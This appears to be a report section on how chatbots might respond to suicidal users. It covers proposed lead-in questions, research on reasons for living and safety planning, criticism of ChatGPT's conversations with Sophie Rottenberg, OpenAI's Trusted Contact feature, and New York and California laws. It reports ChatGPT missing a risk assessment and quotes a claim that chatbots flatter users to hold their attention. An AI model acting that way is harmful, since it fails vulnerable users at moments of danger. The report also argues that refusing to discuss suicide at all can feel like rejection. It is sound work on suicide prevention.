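The Columbia questions are the same for everyone, but a chatbot could use the themes researchers have found in suicide notes to lead into them in a way that fits what the user has just written. The lead-in questions below are proposals, and no study found for this topic has tested whether matching a question to a theme works better than simply asking about suicide.

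| Signal | Possible next question | What the answer would clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | "When you say they'd manage better without you, do you mean if you were dead?" | Whether the user is thinking of death or of leaving a job |
| Farewell | "That sounds like a final goodbye. Are you planning to end your life, and is it today?" | Intent, plan and time |
| Instructions, after an earlier disclosure | "You told me you didn't want to be alive. Are you arranging this because you plan to kill yourself?" | Whether the user is preparing for suicide |
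| Instructions, with no other sign | "Has something happened that made you think about this now?" | Whether there is an ordinary reason, such as surgery |
| Hopelessness | "What feels pointless? Does living feel pointless too?" | What the user has given up on |
| Wish to escape | "What do you most want to stop? Have you thought of dying as a way to stop it?" | Whether "it" means pain, work or life |
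| Apology for something still to come | "What are you expecting to happen to her?" | What the user is sorry for |
| Ambivalence | "What does the part of you that wants to live care about?" | Possible reasons for living |
| Request for a suicide note | "I won't write this, but I don't want to leave it there. Are you in danger right now?" | Immediate safety |

When someone asks an ordinary question about a will or a dog, the chatbot should answer it and also ask a question of its own. Most people who ask such things are not suicidal, and withholding help would be unfair to those who are just planning ahead. If someone discloses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should ask directly about a plan and a time, because a vague question is no longer enough.

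When a user asks for a suicide note, the chatbot should respond to the person before the text. A bare refusal leaves the user alone with their reason for asking. Asking why they want the note can help establish whether they are, for example, writing a novel. If the user is suicidal, the chatbot should keep declining to write the note and ask what they want their family to know. It can then talk with them about their answer, such as "that it wasn't their fault", which they could perhaps tell their family while still alive.

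### What people say kept them alive

Suicide notes contain reasons for dying, but a chatbot's reply may also need to draw out reasons for living. In September 2020, a Reddit user asked formerly suicidal people what had kept them alive a little longer. Resnik, Resnik and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers and those from three similar discussions in *16,648 reasons to live instead of dying by suicide*. A program grouped posts that used similar words, and experts interpreted the groups, merged or discarded some, and arranged the remaining groups under four themes.

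| Theme | Examples | Share, estimated by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Positive foresight | Hope, a turning point, feeling understood, getting through one more day | 54% |
| Concern for others | Not wanting to hurt relatives or leave a pet | 28% |
| Sensory pleasures | Music, food, the next episode of a series | 10% |
| Negative feelings | Spite, fear of surviving an attempt in a worse state | 8% |

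Two outside coders who applied the themes to 79 later posts agreed fairly well (kappa was 0.77 if any theme they chose matched, and 0.63 if their main themes had to match). They judged that 13% of the posts fit none of the four themes. The program could not leave a post without a theme, so the percentages it gives for the themes are probably somewhat too high.

People often named small things as reasons for staying alive. Pets accounted for about 7% of the reasons, compared with under 3% for professional diagnosis and treatment. This doesn't show that pets help more than treatment, because people were asked what had helped them hold on, and many may never have had treatment. But a chatbot should take it seriously if a user wants to stay alive to find out how a series ends. Resnik and colleagues point out that even clinicians can dismiss such reasons as irrelevant, or take spite as a sign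 of resistance.

The theme of concern for others is almost the reverse of perceived burdensomeness, because these respondents realised their death would hurt their family. Resnik and colleagues suggest that clinicians could ask whether anyone would be worse off if the person died, as well as whether others would be better off. If a user writes "They'd manage better without me", a chatbot could ask who would miss the user, or what the user does for the people around them.

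Someone who already feels guilty may take this question as an accusation, and someone with no close family may have no answer. Many suicide notes express affection for family, so the chatbot shouldn't rely on that affection to keep a user alive. It should ask about these ties without arguing that the user owes it to anyone to live.

All the Reddit users had survived at least long enough to post, and Resnik and colleagues don't know how close any of them came to suicide. People who died may have had the same reasons. The study can suggest what to ask about, but it can't show that asking prevents an attempt.

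### What critics saw in Rottenberg's conversations

ChatGPT's replies to Sophie Rottenberg show that a chatbot can list most of the right steps and still handle a disclosure badly. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log for NPR, said ChatGPT was responding to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind.

Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first. She would have asked what they had been like that day, when the first one came, and what had happened just before it. These questions help identify what sets off the thoughts in a particular person, which no general list can do.

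She also criticised ChatGPT for failing to explore why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It did not recognise her shame, tell her that many people in her position have found someone they could trust, or help her find words for telling her parents. A question such as "What are you afraid would happen if you told your therapist?" might have led her to talk about her reasons.

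Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, criticized ChatGPT for making no risk assessment, and said any competent therapist would have made one after some of her daughter's statements. She also thinks it should have challenged her daughter's harsh view of herself. She told Scripps News that chatbots lack the "beneficial friction" of a relationship with a therapist. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that chatbots tend to flatter users rather than push back, because companies design them to hold people's attention.

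Whiteside and Reiley knew Rottenberg had died when they read the log, so hindsight may make the missed opportunities look clearer than they were. Nobody can know whether better questions would have saved her, and she was using an older version of ChatGPT. But the main criticisms don't depend on hindsight, because she had said plainly that she was suicidal, and asking about that would have been reasonable whatever happened later.

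### Users who say a chatbot helped

Other users credit chatbots with keeping them alive. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, collects several such accounts in *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). One woman told The Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. A reader whose partner had died by suicide valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

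In the account most relevant to suicide notes, an anonymous software engineer showed ChatGPT the note she had written. She says it told her it was glad she was still there, then disputed each of her reasons for dying, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. It treated the note as a set of beliefs to question, much as Reiley wanted it to do with her daughter's note. Arguing so forcefully could make another user feel unheard, and we can't tell from the engineer's essay how often the approach works.

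Freedenthal also mentions a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. In a survey of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general chatbot, about two thirds said it had improved their mental health or well-being and 2.9% said it had not. The rest were unsure or found it complicated. People who feel helped may be more willing to answer such a survey, and anyone who died after using a chatbot can't take part. These reports are good evidence that some people value the conversations, but we can't tell from them whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

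They do count against a policy of refusing to discuss suicide at all. Freedenthal argues that refusing encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection to someone who has just found the courage to speak. Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025) is more critical of chatbots, which it describes as imitating empathy without having judgement. But it also treats what patients tell chatbots as an opportunity, and advises psychiatrists to ask patients whether they have told a chatbot anything they haven't told their doctor or family.

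### Making a safety plan

Once a user has disclosed suicidal thoughts, the best-supported brief response is a safety plan, a written list that the person makes with a clinician and can use in a crisis. *Automated Safety Plan Scoring in Outpatient Mental Health Settings* gives six steps, here with entries that Ruth might have made:

1. Personal warning signs: "I'm awake at three, going over the job again."
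2. Things to do alone as a distraction: "Make tea and put the radio on."
3. People and places that offer distraction: "The swimming pool, or my neighbour's kitchen."
4. Friends and family to ask for help: "Tom. Wake him up."
5. Professionals and services: "My doctor, and the crisis line at night."
6. Reducing access to means of suicide: "Ask Tom to help make the house safer."

Some plans add a seventh step for reasons for living, where Ruth might write her daughters' names.

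Trials of safety planning in adults are encouraging. *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants and found that those who made a safety plan had a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour. For every 16 people who received the intervention, about one fewer showed suicidal behaviour. The intervention had no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. Allan House, a psychiatrist, replied that the paper's conclusion was too confident.

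The largest study described in *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* followed 1,640 emergency patients at American veterans' hospitals. Suicidal behaviour was about 45% less likely among patients who received safety planning and follow-up calls than among those who did not, but the researchers did not assign patients to the two groups at random.

For *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent, and followed the 655 who were released. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referrals. A randomly assigned group also made a safety plan with a clinician, who was then supposed to call them four to eight times over six months.

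Over the next year, this group had 42% fewer suicide events (1.82 per person per year, against 3.11), which included attempts, preparations and hospital stays. It had 55% fewer attempts. Time spent with suicidal thoughts did not differ significantly between the groups.

The share of people who had at least one suicide event was almost the same in both groups, at 55% with safety planning and 53% without it. The clearest difference was among people with ten or more events, who made up 3.5% of the safety planning group and 8.6% of the other group. The intervention may therefore have mainly prevented repeated crises rather than first ones.

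The evidence is much weaker for young people. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were few and had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they don't prove that safety planning fails in this age group. But a company can't cite the adult trials as proof that safety planning protects teenagers.

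It is also uncertain how much of the adult benefit a chatbot could reproduce. In the jail trial and the hospital study, a person called participants afterwards. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* concludes that safety planning seems to work better as part of a wider programme than alone. A chatbot could help someone write the plan and bring it up again at any hour, but no trial described here tested that.

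If a chatbot helps with a safety plan, it should make the plan with the user rather than just recommend one. Young adults who helped design a text-message version for *Automated Digital Safety Planning Interventions for Young Adults* wanted a two-way exchange that prompted them for specific answers. ChatGPT told Rottenberg to identify her triggers and list her coping strategies, but left her to do the difficult part herself. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because it came as so many bullet points. Asking her for one warning sign and waiting for the answer would have been closer to the method researchers tested.

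### Handing over to people

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained in assessing suicide risk. When a chatbot gives a crisis line number, the user still has to make that connection, and it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever used the number ChatGPT gave her.

A chatbot could make it easier to reach out by asking whether the user is willing to call or text now, what is stopping them, and whether they would like help with the first sentence. Wilcox would go further and have a trained person join the conversation. Freedenthal also wants AI companies to employ mental health professionals who can take over when someone intends to act soon. False alarms would make this expensive for a service the size of ChatGPT, so a person would probably have to step in only after the user had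 confirmed a plan or an intention.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, can alert someone the user knows. Users can name one adult, who has a week to accept, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If ChatGPT detects a serious concern about self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them first. Trained reviewers then assess the case, and OpenAI aims for them to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends a short message to tell the contact that self-harm came up and ask them to check in. It includes a link to advice on handling such conversations, but no part of the chat.

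Telling the user before notifying anyone is a good feature, because many people turn to chatbots out of fear of losing control over who finds out. It also gives the user a chance to speak first. But a user who doesn't want help may stop writing or deny everything.

Wilcox calls the feature a small step in the right direction, but notes that it is optional, that a person can use another account, and that a friend who declines the invitation may add to the user's distress. Chatterjee reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. Because the contact has to accept first, the feature may not help someone who looks for it only during a crisis. People who hide their suicidal thoughts from everyone, as Rottenberg did, may also be the least likely to name a contact.

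A calm conversation about a safety plan might be a better time to suggest naming a contact, since the plan's fourth step already asks whom the person would turn to, but this too is untested. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption", but didn't say how many users had named a contact or how often the feature was used. Outsiders can't tell whether the feature helps without data on alerts, review times and what happened afterwards.

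### What the law requires

Two American states regulate how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect users' expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. Both laws concern chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, so whether they apply to a general assistant may depend on how the product works and how people use it.

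Neither law requires the chatbot to ask about a plan, make a safety plan or alert anyone. An operator could meet the duty to refer by showing the kind of notice that critics consider insufficient. Dan Gerl, a lawyer, told Scripps News that chatbots, unlike licensed therapists, have no duty to report danger.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. It must give the number of crisis referrals and describe two kinds of protocols: those for detecting and responding to users' suicidal ideation, and those that prohibit the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions. If companies interpret that prohibition broadly, they may train chatbots to avoid the direct questions that the research supports. The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret, since a company could make more of them by detecting more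 suicidal users or by raising more false alarms.

SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define which methods qualify. Coding schemes for suicide notes would be poor candidates on their own. Researchers developed them on texts by people who had usually gone beyond ideation to intent, and have not shown that counting apologies, farewells or instructions measures ideation in living people. The Columbia scale fits the law's wording much better because it includes direct questions about suicidal thoughts and grades the answers by severity.

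An operator could still use themes from suicide notes to decide when a chatbot should ask about suicide. To present the themes as part of an evidence-based measure, the operator would need to compare them with users' answers to the Columbia questions, including answers from users whose messages contained none of the themes. Burdensomeness would be the best theme to start with, because it distinguished people with strong suicidal ideation from other users of the Japanese email service.
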